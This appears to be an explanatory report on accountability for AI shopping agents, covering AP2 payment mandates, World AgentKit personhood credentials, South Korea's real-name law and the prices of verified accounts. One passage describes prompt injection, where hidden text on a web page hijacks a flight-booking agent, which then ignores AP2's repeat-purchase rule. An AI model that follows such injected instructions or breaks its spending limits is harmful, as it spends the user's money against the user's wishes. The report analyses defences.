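AP2 gives the parties to a disputed charge better evidence, but leaves the decision about who pays to the card networks, each of which sets its own liability rules. Version 0.1 of AP2 lists the evidence that would matter in common disputes. The table below applies this list to the flight. Its last column is an inference that a card network could reject.

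| What happened | Main evidence | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller approved the exact ticket and later calls the charge fraud | The traveller's signed approval | The airline |
| The agent chose the wrong date, and the traveller approved it | The signed approval, which shows the wrong date | The airline |
| The agent bought a $450 ticket on its own | The signed limit, compared with the charge | The traveller |
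| The airline took the money and issued no ticket | The mandate and payment record, with no proof of delivery | The traveller |
| A thief took over the traveller's account and used the agent | Records of the login and of the signing | Unclear, since the thief's mandates may be valid |

In the $450 case, the wallet company should have refused the payment, since the current version requires it to compare every purchase with the limits. It would be reasonable to charge the loss to whichever company skipped its check, and the signed records would help identify that company.

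A harder case is a ticket that meets every condition and is still a bad choice, such as a $385 flight with a 14-hour stopover and no refund. The mandates match the purchase, so they support the airline, and the traveller's best remaining claim is probably against the agent's operator. AP2 offers little help with that claim. Version 0.1 states that responsibility should almost always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if it made a wrong decision that mattered. An agent has no money, so presumably the operator would have to pay, but the operator isn't on that list. Version 0.2 explains how to verify the evidence but omits the dispute procedure.

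The law of agency may fill part of the gap. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which South and colleagues discuss, a principal can be responsible for acts that a third party reasonably believes the agent is authorised to perform, even if the principal never allowed them. A delegation token can protect the traveller as well as the airline, because an airline that has received a signed $400 limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend $450.

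South and colleagues also cite a dispute in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. That case supports holding a company responsible for its own agent, but it doesn't settle what a customer owes when another company's agent buys the wrong thing. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents in April 2026.

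### Support and actual use

The figures that Google and Visa quote measure support and potential reach, not how often agents have bought something through these protocols or how often customers have disputed those purchases. Google said that more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Visa says more than 175 million merchant locations accept its cards. AP2's documentation offers sample code, which suggests the protocol is still at an early stage.

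Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. The alliance's working groups are to continue developing the specification, which could make it easier for Google's competitors to adopt it.

AP2 may also spread through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared set of rules for agents and online shops. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, once a shop and an agent's platform have both declared support for AP2, the shop must refuse any order without a Checkout Mandate. Without this rule, a hijacked agent could leave the mandate out.

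Critics' worry about gatekeepers in Web Bot Auth also applies to both payment schemes. Visa decides which agents enter its registry, and version 0.1 of AP2 expected companies to begin with hand-picked lists of trusted agents. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict credential requirements tend to select for resources more than for trustworthiness. They add that people whose legitimate agents get blocked keep using them through channels that nobody monitors.

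### When a valid mandate leads to the wrong purchase

In the traveller's instruction, "before Friday" could be the deadline for buying the ticket or for arriving in Chicago. AP2's standard conditions include a date for the payment but not for the departure, so the agent would have to list suitable flights one by one or rely on a condition that developers had added. If the agent took Friday as the deadline for buying, it might list flights on Saturday, and a traveller who only skimmed the screen might approve them. The traveller would then miss Thursday's meeting, even though every signature was valid. South and colleagues warn that people may overlook such errors, especially when the rules are long.

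An attacker can also turn a correctly authorised agent against its user through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page that lists cheap flights. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the hijacked agent's credentials remain valid. Its software and keys haven't changed, so it still passes all the checks while following the attacker's instructions.

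AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker, so they aim to limit the damage. If a suitable flight costs $220 and hidden text steers the agent to one for $385, the traveller loses $165. The most the traveller can lose is the spending limit minus the fair price, or the whole limit if the ticket is worthless. The loss could be much larger if the agent had the card number, because it could then spend up to the card's own limit. The traveller can reduce the possible loss further by setting the spending limit at $250 and raising it only if the agent finds nothing.

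The limit works only if the agent can't spend up to it repeatedly. AP2 forbids an agent from signing a second purchase under the same mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. A hijacked agent may ignore this rule, so the documentation suggests having ordinary code check each purchase before signing it. Wallet companies and card networks may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If three orders went through at once, the traveller would again owe almost $1,200. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds an enforced single-use rule to AP2 to prevent such reuse.

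A traveller who notices the hijacking will want to cancel the mandate. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but with a Thursday deadline, Monday's mandate stays valid for about three days. It also recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but this helps little when that agent has been hijacked. The specification does not cover cancelling through a separate app, such as a bank's. Otsuka and colleagues describe another protocol in which a login provider immediately notifies the affected services when it withdraws access. A similar notice from the wallet company could stop a hijacked agent long before the mandate expires.

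### Sites without accounts or payments

Delegation credentials are most useful to sites that already know their users or charge them. To learn whose agent was visiting, a news site that anyone can read would have to introduce a login, and its readers would lose their anonymity. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

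The restaurant is somewhere in between, because it can choose to charge a deposit. If it charges $20 a table, an agent with a signed limit of $20 can't book six tables, provided the companies handling the payments enforce the limit across all bookings.

A delegation from a free account gives a site much less protection. South and colleagues allow a delegation to rest on as little as an email account, which leaves the site open to Sybil attacks. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. He could have used each of those accounts to issue a valid delegation to an agent. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with a personhood credential, which shows that a real and distinct person is behind an account. World ID is one such credential.

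## World AgentKit and personhood credentials: proving that a person stands behind an agent

A restaurant that takes free bookings without a login has no account or card linking an agent to its diner. If one diner fails to show up six times, the restaurant can block the whole booking company but not that diner. If each agent carried proof that one particular person stood behind it, the restaurant could block the diner responsible without asking for a name.

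*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how such proof could work. A personhood credential shows a website that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. The issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity, gives each person at most one. The holder uses a different pseudonym on each website, so nobody can connect their visits to different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

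### How a personhood credential works

To limit each person to one credential, an issuer has to recognise people who come back for another. It can check a document such as a passport, measure a part of the body such as the iris, or rely on enrolled people to vouch for newcomers. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, body measurements are sensitive data, and a person with two separate circles of friends might get each circle to vouch for them.

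In the design that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer keeps a list of public keys, one for each enrolled person, and each person keeps the matching private key. When a person visits a website, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold the private key for one of the public keys on the list without revealing anything else. The phone also sends a nullifier, which serves as the person's pseudonym at that site.

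Adler and colleagues argue that this will keep working as AI improves, because software can't turn up in person and can't break modern cryptography. Limiting each person to one credential per issuer also makes Sybil attacks harder. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US telecoms regulator during its consultation on net neutrality. If the regulator had accepted one comment per credential, and each person could hold credentials from five issuers, the senders would have needed the help of about 3.6 million people.

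A personhood credential limits how much one person can do, but it doesn't stop them from doing harm. Someone can still have an AI run their verified dating profile to deceive a match, though they can't do this with a thousand profiles at once.

Adler and colleagues also suggested attaching the credentials to agents. The credential would show that a real person had sent the agent. If that person let the agent cause harm, the website could suspend the credential to stop them from sending another.

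### From an iris scan to a signed request

World, formerly called Worldcoin, has built a system of this kind. Its credential is World ID, and it released AgentKit, its toolkit for agents, in beta on 17 March 2026. World's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*, gives the example of an assistant that websites block when it tries to "book a table at a restaurant".

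Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, and they thank an employee of Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World's technology, for contributing to the paper's ideas. They state that the paper doesn't endorse World ID, and they didn't assess whether World ID meets their requirements.

Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent* gives instructions for the agent's side of the exchange, and Exa's *World AgentKit* describes how a search service for agents uses it. Applied to the restaurant, the process would go like this:

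1. The diner looks into an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their irises, and receives a World ID in an app on their phone.
2. The diner registers the agent's wallet, a pair of keys that can sign messages and hold digital money. The app produces a zero-knowledge proof, and a public registry called AgentBook records the wallet's address next to an anonymous code for the diner.
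3. The agent asks the restaurant's server for a table. The server replies with a short text to sign, which contains the site's name, the page, the time and a random number.
4. The agent signs the text with the wallet's private key and sends the request again. By default it has five minutes to do so.
5. The server checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds the diner's code.
6. The server checks how many bookings that code has already made, and accepts or refuses the new one.

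The diner needs to register each wallet only once. After that, the restaurant sees an ordinary digital signature and a registry entry, and the agent can keep making requests while the diner is asleep.

### 100 agents, three free uses

AgentKit works alongside x402, a payment protocol named after the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". Coinbase and Cloudflare developed x402, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. A server that uses x402 answers a request with a price, and the agent pays in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. A server that adds AgentKit can give agents with a person behind them free access, a discount, or a number of free uses before they have to pay.

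*World AgentKit Explained*, by a co-founder of the marketing software company Emelia, gives the example of a ticket scalper who runs 100 agents, each with its own wallet, on a site that offers three free uses (Niels, 2026). The scalper would get 300 free uses if the site counted wallets, but only three if it counted people, because all 100 wallets lead to the same code in AgentBook. The scalper would then have to pay for the other 297.

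Exa is more generous. Each month, it gives each person 100 free searches and 100 free requests for the contents of pages, shared among all their agents. Someone with 100 agents therefore gets an average of one of each per agent. When the allowance runs out, the agents have to pay until the next calendar month.

Niels points out that payment alone doesn't stop one person from opening hundreds of wallets and paying from each. This hardly matters to a seller with plenty to sell, such as Exa, which earns the same from 10,000 paid searches whether they come from one customer or a thousand. It becomes a problem when supply is short. If a concert sells 500 tickets at $50 and they resell for $80, a scalper will buy all of them. The organiser could deter scalpers by raising the price to $80, but that would also shut out many of the fans it wanted to protect.

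World tested a per-person limit by selling 500 hats. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*, agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, with one hat for each verified person, however many agents that person ran. Buyers in the US, Germany, Japan and the UK claimed all 500. The sale shows that the limit works in a real shop, but not that it would survive an attack, because few people would go to much trouble for a second promotional hat.

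### Enrolment and use

World announced in July 2024 that it had reached six million sign-ups, making it by far the largest system of its kind that Adler and colleagues listed. Proof of Humanity, a rival, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

In October 2026, World announced that the video service Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting its technology. Verified participants in a Zoom call get a blue badge, according to Jeff John Roberts in the Fortune newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). The badge is meant to show that they are human and are who they say they are, which goes further than AgentKit's anonymous code. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* reports that the new tools for banks also include verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026).

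Unchained reports that World has also opened AgentKit to individuals, who can now connect agents such as Claude Code and Codex without being developers. Companies have announced little about how many people have done so, though the hat sale accounts for 500.

### One code for every website

Adler and colleagues want each person to have a different pseudonym at every site. AgentKit, as Exa documents it, doesn't appear to provide this. AgentBook links each wallet to a code, and any site that looks up the diner's wallet finds the same code. Using a separate wallet for each site wouldn't help, because the count per person works only if all the diner's wallets lead to one code.

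A restaurant and a pharmacy could therefore compare lists and learn that the same person had visited both. AgentKit would not give either of them a name, but a shop that posts a hat to a customer needs a name and address, which it could link to the code. Anyone who obtained the shop's records could then recognise that customer wherever else the code appeared.

According to Niels, World says that an agent transmits no personal information when it presents its proof. Even if that is true of every visit, the visits taken together can still identify a person.

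### A unique person without a name

Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, says in eWeek's *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions* that World ID shows that "someone is a real and a unique human". He adds that websites can still block users they suspect of bad faith.

He has also compared AgentKit to giving an agent "power of attorney", which is less accurate. A power of attorney identifies the person who grants it and specifies what the agent may do. AgentBook contains only a wallet address and a code, and the text the agent signs doesn't include how many tables the diner wanted. The restaurant knows that a person registered this agent at some point, but not whether they asked for this booking.

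The table shows what the restaurant could do after six no-shows if it had only the AgentKit proof.

| What the restaurant wants to do | Possible with the proof alone? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each person to one table per evening | Yes | Nothing |
| Refuse this diner next time | Yes | Its own list of blocked codes |
| Charge for the empty tables | No | A card or a deposit |
| Show that the diner wanted six tables | No | A record signed by the diner, such as a payment mandate |
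| Sue the diner | No | A name and an address |

Adler and colleagues acknowledge the last of these gaps. Many legal scholars want people to be liable for harm that their agents cause, but the victim first has to know whom to sue, and a personhood credential alone doesn't identify that person.

According to Unchained, World wants AgentKit to become the "accountability layer" for an economy of agents. AgentKit provides part of that accountability, because it lets a site penalize a person by blocking them and all their agents. To recover damages, the site needs something else, such as a deposit. A restaurant, for example, could collect one through x402 without learning the diner's name.

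Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, treats a customer account as a substitute for proof that a person is behind an agent. It offers a special browser that bot-protection companies recognise. An agent that pays through x402 without an account has to provide this proof through AgentKit before it can use that browser. Subscribers can use it without this check, presumably because Browserbase already knows whom to bill and whom to cut off.

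### Is a ban enough of a sanction?

Supporters of personhood credentials can reply that a site doesn't need a person's name if its bans last. A banned user today can often open a new account within minutes, which a limit of one credential per person would prevent. In *zkagent*, hamr0 makes this case for a planned system that would scan passports instead of irises. All of a banned person's agents would stay banned, because there is "no second passport to re-register with".

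Some people do have a second passport, because they have two nationalities. Even without that loophole, a ban hurts only as much as the access was worth. Suppose a diner values being able to book at the restaurant at $40, and careless bookings have a 50% chance of leading to a ban. The diner would lose $20 on average, which is enough to encourage most people to cancel a table they don't need, but a tourist on their last night in town would lose nothing. In either case, the restaurant gets no money for its empty tables.

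How far the ban reaches depends on privacy. If the diner has a different pseudonym at each restaurant, as Adler and colleagues recommend, a ban at one has no effect at the others. AgentKit's single code would let restaurants share a blocklist, making the threat of a ban much more serious, but only because the code would also let them track their customers. A big booking platform could achieve the same reach with one pseudonym per diner, since its ban would cover thousands of restaurants.

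People lose phones, so an issuer has to be able to cancel a credential and replace it. If the replacement produces new pseudonyms, banned users have another way to evade a ban, because they can report a phone lost and start afresh. If it produces the old ones, the ban survives, but the issuer has to keep enough information to connect the person to their earlier credential. Adler and colleagues warn that making replacement too easy weakens the limit of one credential per person. They also suggest letting people ask an issuer to forget them, which weakens the limit too, because an issuer that has fully forgotten someone can't tell that they have enrolled before.

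A ban that nobody can escape also makes mistakes worse. A thief who copies the agent's private key can book tables as the diner, and the restaurant will block the diner's code. Today the diner could open a new account. With one credential for life, they would depend on the restaurant to hear an appeal from someone it can't identify.

So a lasting ban mainly deters people who want to keep using a valuable service. A cap on bookings is more dependable because it works even if the restaurant never finds out who is abusing its booking system.

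### Rented and coerced credentials

Both caps and bans depend on the person behind the agent being the one who enrolled. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limits. People would verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent. They base this prediction on similar trades, such as the resale of social media accounts, and don't report any cases of rented World IDs.

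AgentKit's design seems to make renting a World ID fairly easy. The registration command accepts any wallet address, so a scalper could pay someone with a World ID to approve the scalper's wallet in their app. The World ID holder wouldn't have to do anything after that, and a ticket site would receive a valid signature linked to a unique human.

The limit per person would still cost the scalper money. Suppose a concert allows two tickets per person, each ticket resells at a $30 profit, and a credential rents for $10 (an invented price; the next section looks at what verified accounts have sold for). The scalper makes $60 from each credential and keeps $50 after paying the rent, or $5,000 from 100 credentials. Renting adds $5 to the cost of each ticket, over 1,000 times the third of a cent it takes to get past most CAPTCHAs, but scalping would lose money only if the rent rose above $60. Niels's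 claim that AgentKit makes anti-scalping rules "genuinely enforceable" therefore depends on the rental price of a credential, which nobody has established.

Rechecking people from time to time would raise that price. Adler and colleagues' definition requires that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove they are still the person who enrolled. World already has a suitable check for Zoom users, in which the app compares an image from their phone's camera with the record from the Orb. If a ticket site required this check before each purchase, a person who had rented out their World ID would have to be available every time, but so would every honest customer, including those who used an agent because they were busy.

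A camera can't show whether the person in front of it is acting freely. A violent partner or an employer could be standing next to them, insisting on the scan. Pressure can also be milder. According to Roberts in Nusca's newsletter, the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. An employee who needs the badge for important calls may not feel able to refuse.

### Iris scans and regulators

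Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects data. Adler and colleagues reported in August 2024 that authorities in several jurisdictions had investigated the company, and that some governments had restricted its data collection because they said it broke local law. Some of those restrictions were later lifted or overturned. In March 2026, Niels still considered it an open question whether World could satisfy regulators.

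World answers that it doesn't keep the raw biometric data after verification. Roberts, in Nusca's newsletter, reports that the system encrypts people's identities so that the company can't read them, and that it has no central database of individuals. Sada says that users don't have to give World their photo and that everything is "open source and auditable". He expects people to get used to the Orb as they got used to Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader.

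The comparison with Touch ID leaves out what each system has to check. Touch ID only has to check whether a finger belongs to the owner of one phone, so the fingerprint data can stay on that phone. World has to check whether a newcomer has ever enrolled anywhere, so a record of every enrolled person's irises has to exist in a form that new scans can be compared against, even if it is encrypted and split up. People can't change their irises if that record is compromised.

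Publishing the designs helps, but Adler and colleagues say it doesn't fully solve the problem of trusting the hardware. An expert can inspect the plans for an Orb without knowing whether the one in a shopping centre was built to them.

### People without a credential

Many people will not have a World ID, because they live far from an Orb, don't own a suitable phone or don't want their eyes scanned. World's method has an advantage over government documents, since nearly everyone has irises. But Adler and colleagues note that biometric systems can be less accurate for some groups than for others.

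A voluntary credential can also become hard to refuse. Once most honest people have one, anyone without it looks more suspicious, just as unsigned bots look worse once most honest ones sign. Economists call this unraveling. Adler and colleagues present it as a benefit because it would reveal bad agents without a formal requirement. That works only if all honest people can easily get a credential. Otherwise, a refugee without papers or someone who objects to iris scans would look as suspicious as a scalper.

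A site can reduce this problem by requiring credentials only for extras, not for basic access. For example, an agent without a World ID can still pay for Exa's searches. The restaurant could let anyone book one table and ask for proof only from those who want more.

### One issuer or several

If most websites came to rely on World ID, World would have a lot of power over who can send an agent. Adler and colleagues write that a single issuer in that position could decide which uses to support, leave people who object to its methods with no alternative, or secretly issue credentials to people who don't exist. They add that some existing systems, including Worldcoin, have their own cryptocurrency, which may complicate the issuer's financial relationship with its users.

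They would prefer several issuers, and some alternatives already exist. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a similar credential. *Self Agent ID* links agents to passport-based proofs and lets a site set how many agents each person may use.

But each additional issuer weakens the limit. If the restaurant accepts credentials from World, Self and British Columbia, and allows one table per credential, a diner with all three can book three tables, and the restaurant has to ban that diner three times. Adler and colleagues accept this because three is still far from unlimited. A restaurant could probably tolerate it too, but the organisers of an online vote could not. They would have to choose a single issuer and exclude everyone without its credential.

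## South Korea's real-name rule and the trade in verified accounts

From July 2007 to August 2012, South Korea required its largest websites to check who their users were before letting them post. Readers still saw only a nickname, but the site could link it to a real person, and the police could ask the site for the name. The Korean rule is the closest thing to a test of a law that would make every AI agent traceable to a named person, since both rely on the same idea.

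### What the rule required

The real-name rule followed a run of online harassment around 2005. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) describes one case in which a woman on the subway refused to clean up after her dog and a witness posted photographs of her. Within days, strangers had published her identity and details of her past. The National Assembly first required identity checks on election forums and then, in January 2007, passed the general rule.

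The Constitutional Court of Korea's August 2012 decision, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, describes how the rule worked. At first it covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks, which it regarded as private.

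Sites could check identity by fax, in person or with a digital certificate, but they mostly relied on credit-rating agencies. An agency checked the user's name against their resident registration number (South Korea's national identity number) or against a phone or credit card number. The site then had to keep the identity data until six months after the user's post came down, or indefinitely if the post was never removed.

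### Did people write less abuse?

The regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). That is about nine fewer malicious comments per 1,000, under a rule that also made the people who wrote the 861 harmless ones identify themselves. The figure has no comparison group, so something other than the rule may explain the fall.

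Cho and Kim collected about two million posts from a portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and, for comparison, a smaller set from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted the posts that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule took effect, and did the same for the matching period of 2006. On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swearing rose by 0.7 percentage points in 2006 and fell by 1.5 in 2007, which suggests that the rule lowered it by about 2.2 points, or more than a third. On the newspaper forum, the share hardly changed.

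The effect is real, but its cause is hard to identify. Most large Korean sites had already asked for resident numbers at sign-up, and existing members didn't have to do anything new, so the portal probably knew little more about its users in August than in June. The effect may have come from people hearing about the law and remembering that online libel could mean up to three years in prison.

It is also unclear whose behaviour changed. Overall, swearing fell most clearly among people who posted more than 15 times a month. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had used swear words before the law took effect, the occasional posters swore less and the most active ones swore more. Some of the overall fall may therefore come from a change in who was posting.

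Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, studied another community portal for ten days before and ten days after the start date. Abuse fell in replies but not in the posts that opened a discussion. People also wrote fewer posts and replies, and deleted more of what they had written. On the forums that Cho and Kim studied, any such drop in activity didn't last.

The result least favourable to the rule comes from the end of the period, during the election campaign of April 2012. By then the regulator had announced that the rule would end, and some news sites had stopped checking identities. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites, five of which still verified their users. They searched for 651 abusive terms and found more of them on the sites that verified users.

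| Study and setting | Abusive share before the rule, or without checks | Abusive share after the rule, or with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, internet forums, 2007 and 2008 | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| Cho and Kim, nickname forum, 2007 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| The same forum in 2006, with no rule in either period | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Cho and Kim, real-name newspaper forum, 2007 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Cho and Kwon, 26 news sites, April 2012 | 11.5% | 18.1% |

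Very active commenters wrote more of the comments on the verifying sites, but that doesn't fully explain the gap in the last row. With the same mix of light, moderate and heavy commenters as the other sites, the verifying sites would still have had about 17% abusive comments. But Cho and Kwon assume that sites kept or dropped the check more or less at random, which is a strong assumption with only five verifying sites. A newspaper with angrier readers may have had more reason to keep the check. So the study doesn't show that verification makes people ruder, though its results are hard to reconcile with a large and lasting deterrent effect.

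The same study found insults in 10.7% of comments from people who logged in with a social media account, compared with 17.0% for everyone else. People may care more that their friends can see what they write than that a prosecutor could trace it. However, people chose how to log in, so the calmer ones may simply have preferred the social account.

### The breach at Nate and Cyworld

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from Nate, a portal, and Cyworld, a social network, both owned by SK Communications. The stolen data included names, user IDs, passwords, email addresses and national identity numbers, according to AP's *SKorea* (2011). South Korea had about 50 million people at the time.

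Inside Privacy, a blog on privacy law, argued that the real-name law had made the breach worse, though it noted that some of the more sensitive data was reportedly encrypted. The law was only partly to blame. Large sites had collected identity numbers before 2007, and since the regulator exempted social networks, Cyworld may have held them for its own reasons. But the law did require covered sites to keep identity data rather than delete it early.

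Such a theft also weakens the check, because anyone who has somebody else's name and number can pass at a site that verifies people by matching the two. Once thieves had decrypted one company's numbers, they could have used them at any site that relied on the same match.

Within weeks, the government was planning to abolish the rule. The Constitutional Court got there first.

### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

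The case came from three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites, and from Media Today, an online news publisher that the regulator had added to its list. The judges ruled for them unanimously on 23 August 2012.

The Constitutional Court of Korea accepted the aim of the real-name rule. It agreed that people who know they can be identified may be more careful, and that a victim needs to find out whom to sue. It also rejected the argument that identity checks amounted to censorship, because the checks didn't depend on a post's content.

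The Constitutional Court struck the rule down because the state could pursue the same aim by less intrusive means. The police could trace many offenders through their IP addresses, sites could take posts down, and victims could claim damages afterwards. Offenders could escape an IP trace by using another person's computer, but they could also escape the identity check by using another person's name and resident number. The judges also objected that sites might keep records indefinitely, and that foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident number couldn't post at all.

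The judges could find little benefit to weigh against these costs. The regulator's own research showed no significant drop in defamatory posts, and Korean users were moving to foreign sites. In 2009 Google refused to verify YouTube users and switched off uploads and comments for anyone whose country setting was South Korea. Users could get around this simply by choosing another country, Global Voices reports.

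The ruling did not prohibit narrower identity-check requirements. In 2022 the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### The market for phone-verified accounts

Most platforms now text a code to the user's phone number, a weaker check than asking for a national identity number. They assume that each phone number costs money and belongs to somebody. Vendors evade the check with racks of SIM cards. The buyer picks a platform and a country, the platform texts its code to one of the vendor's numbers, and the buyer enters the code the vendor received.

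The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a study of this trade that appeared in Science in December 2025. The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and built a price index from the larger ones. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, they chose vendors of comparable quality whose prices and stock a script could read. The script recorded both for each country on more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

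| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Shopify and Grindr, worldwide | $0.08 |

These are asking prices, and the index weights them by how many verifications each vendor has in stock, so a million cheap codes would lower the average even if nobody bought them.

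The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them, while a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. If both charged the average US price of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second.

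Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Both apps show the user's phone number, so anyone who wants to pass as a local voter has to buy a local number. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

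### What a price per account measures

Like the price of solving a CAPTCHA, the price of a verified account deters only people who expect to earn less than that from the account before the platform bans it. A spammer who makes a tenth of a cent per comment would break even after 100 comments at the British price and 4,930 at the Japanese one. If a restaurant relied on phone verification and blocked a diner after six no-shows, the diner could get a new account for ten cents.

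The ticket scalper who makes $60 from two tickets would still keep $55 after paying even the Japanese price. The $10 rent assumed earlier for a World ID was about twice the Japanese price. Nobody has measured what a real World ID rents for, but it might well be more, since one company can't enrol thousands of irises the way it can buy thousands of SIM cards.

The price of a verified account is an unreliable measure of how strong the check is. WhatsApp's price rose before elections, although there is no sign that its check had become stricter. Even a low price may overstate what an attacker pays, as Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* using 2013–2014 prices for phone-verified Google accounts. A single code cost 14 cents, while a bulk SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. If a SIM costs K and serves m accounts, and each account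 needs c for other things such as an email address, the cost per account is K/m + c. With c at 0.57 cents, an attacker who used each SIM for five accounts paid 3.4 to 9.0 cents per account. A designer who assumed one code per account would have estimated 14.6 cents, or 1.6 to 4.3 times the actual cost.

In the model, making verification more expensive by raising the price of single codes costs honest users more and doesn't affect an attacker who has SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number works better. At 42 cents a SIM, the limit raises the attacker's cost to that of buying single codes. It costs a person with one account nothing, although a family that shares a phone might exceed it.

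A platform can set that limit only for its own accounts. According to Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost from popular apps before selling verifications for the others cheaply. If many sites accepted the same personhood credential, someone renting it could likewise use up the allowance at each one.

### Who held Discord's identity documents

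Photos of passports are harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers, but they do more damage when they leak. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs that more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord had submitted for age checks. The attackers claimed to have over 2.1 million photos.

In its statement of 9 October 2025, Discord blamed a customer-service contractor, 5CA, and said its own systems had not been breached. According to Proton, a company that sells privacy software, 5CA denied that it had handled the IDs for Discord or been hacked. These conflicting accounts make it hard for users to know which company to complain to.

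Specialist firms that check documents for many customers can lose far more at once. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reports that a breach at IDScan.net exposed scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, and that a criminal service then sold the scans. Many of them may come from shop counters and kiosks, so the case is weaker evidence about websites than Discord's. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that IDScan learned of the breach around the day a journalist made it public.

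Leaks of this kind mostly hurt people who followed the rules, because they submitted real documents showing their faces and addresses. Abusers can pay to skip the check, as they do with CAPTCHAs. Those who bought an account from a vendor appear in the leaked file under a stranger's details, if at all.

### What verification still achieves

Some abusers aren't determined enough to buy an account. Many insults come from people who are briefly angry, and a reminder that the site knows their name may be enough to stop them. This fits the fall in swearing that Cho and Kim found. Cho and Kim also mention prosecutions under the Korean law. An IP address might have led the police to some of the same people, as the judges argued, but many users can share one. A name gets a victim to court faster if it belongs to the person who wrote the post.

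*Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) judged the Korean policy more favorably than the court did, calling it a partial success that had kept public support. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name checks at different times and found that information quality improved on the one that verified. Verification may deter false stock tips more than insults, since people who spread false tips are more likely to have something to lose.

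Higher prices also help against bulk abuse. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X. Verifying that many accounts costs $114 at the average British price and about $5,600 at the average Japanese price. That difference would matter to a small-time fraudster, though perhaps not to a government. But if a platform doesn't show where an account comes from, the fraudster can buy in the cheapest country.

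### How far the comparison with agents goes

The Korean studies counted insults, but restaurants worry about empty tables. Someone in the middle of an argument may stop when they remember that the police can find them, whereas a scalper decides in advance to send out 100 agents to make money. The studies are therefore weak evidence of whether having to give a real name would deter a scalper, and the prices of verified accounts are a better guide.

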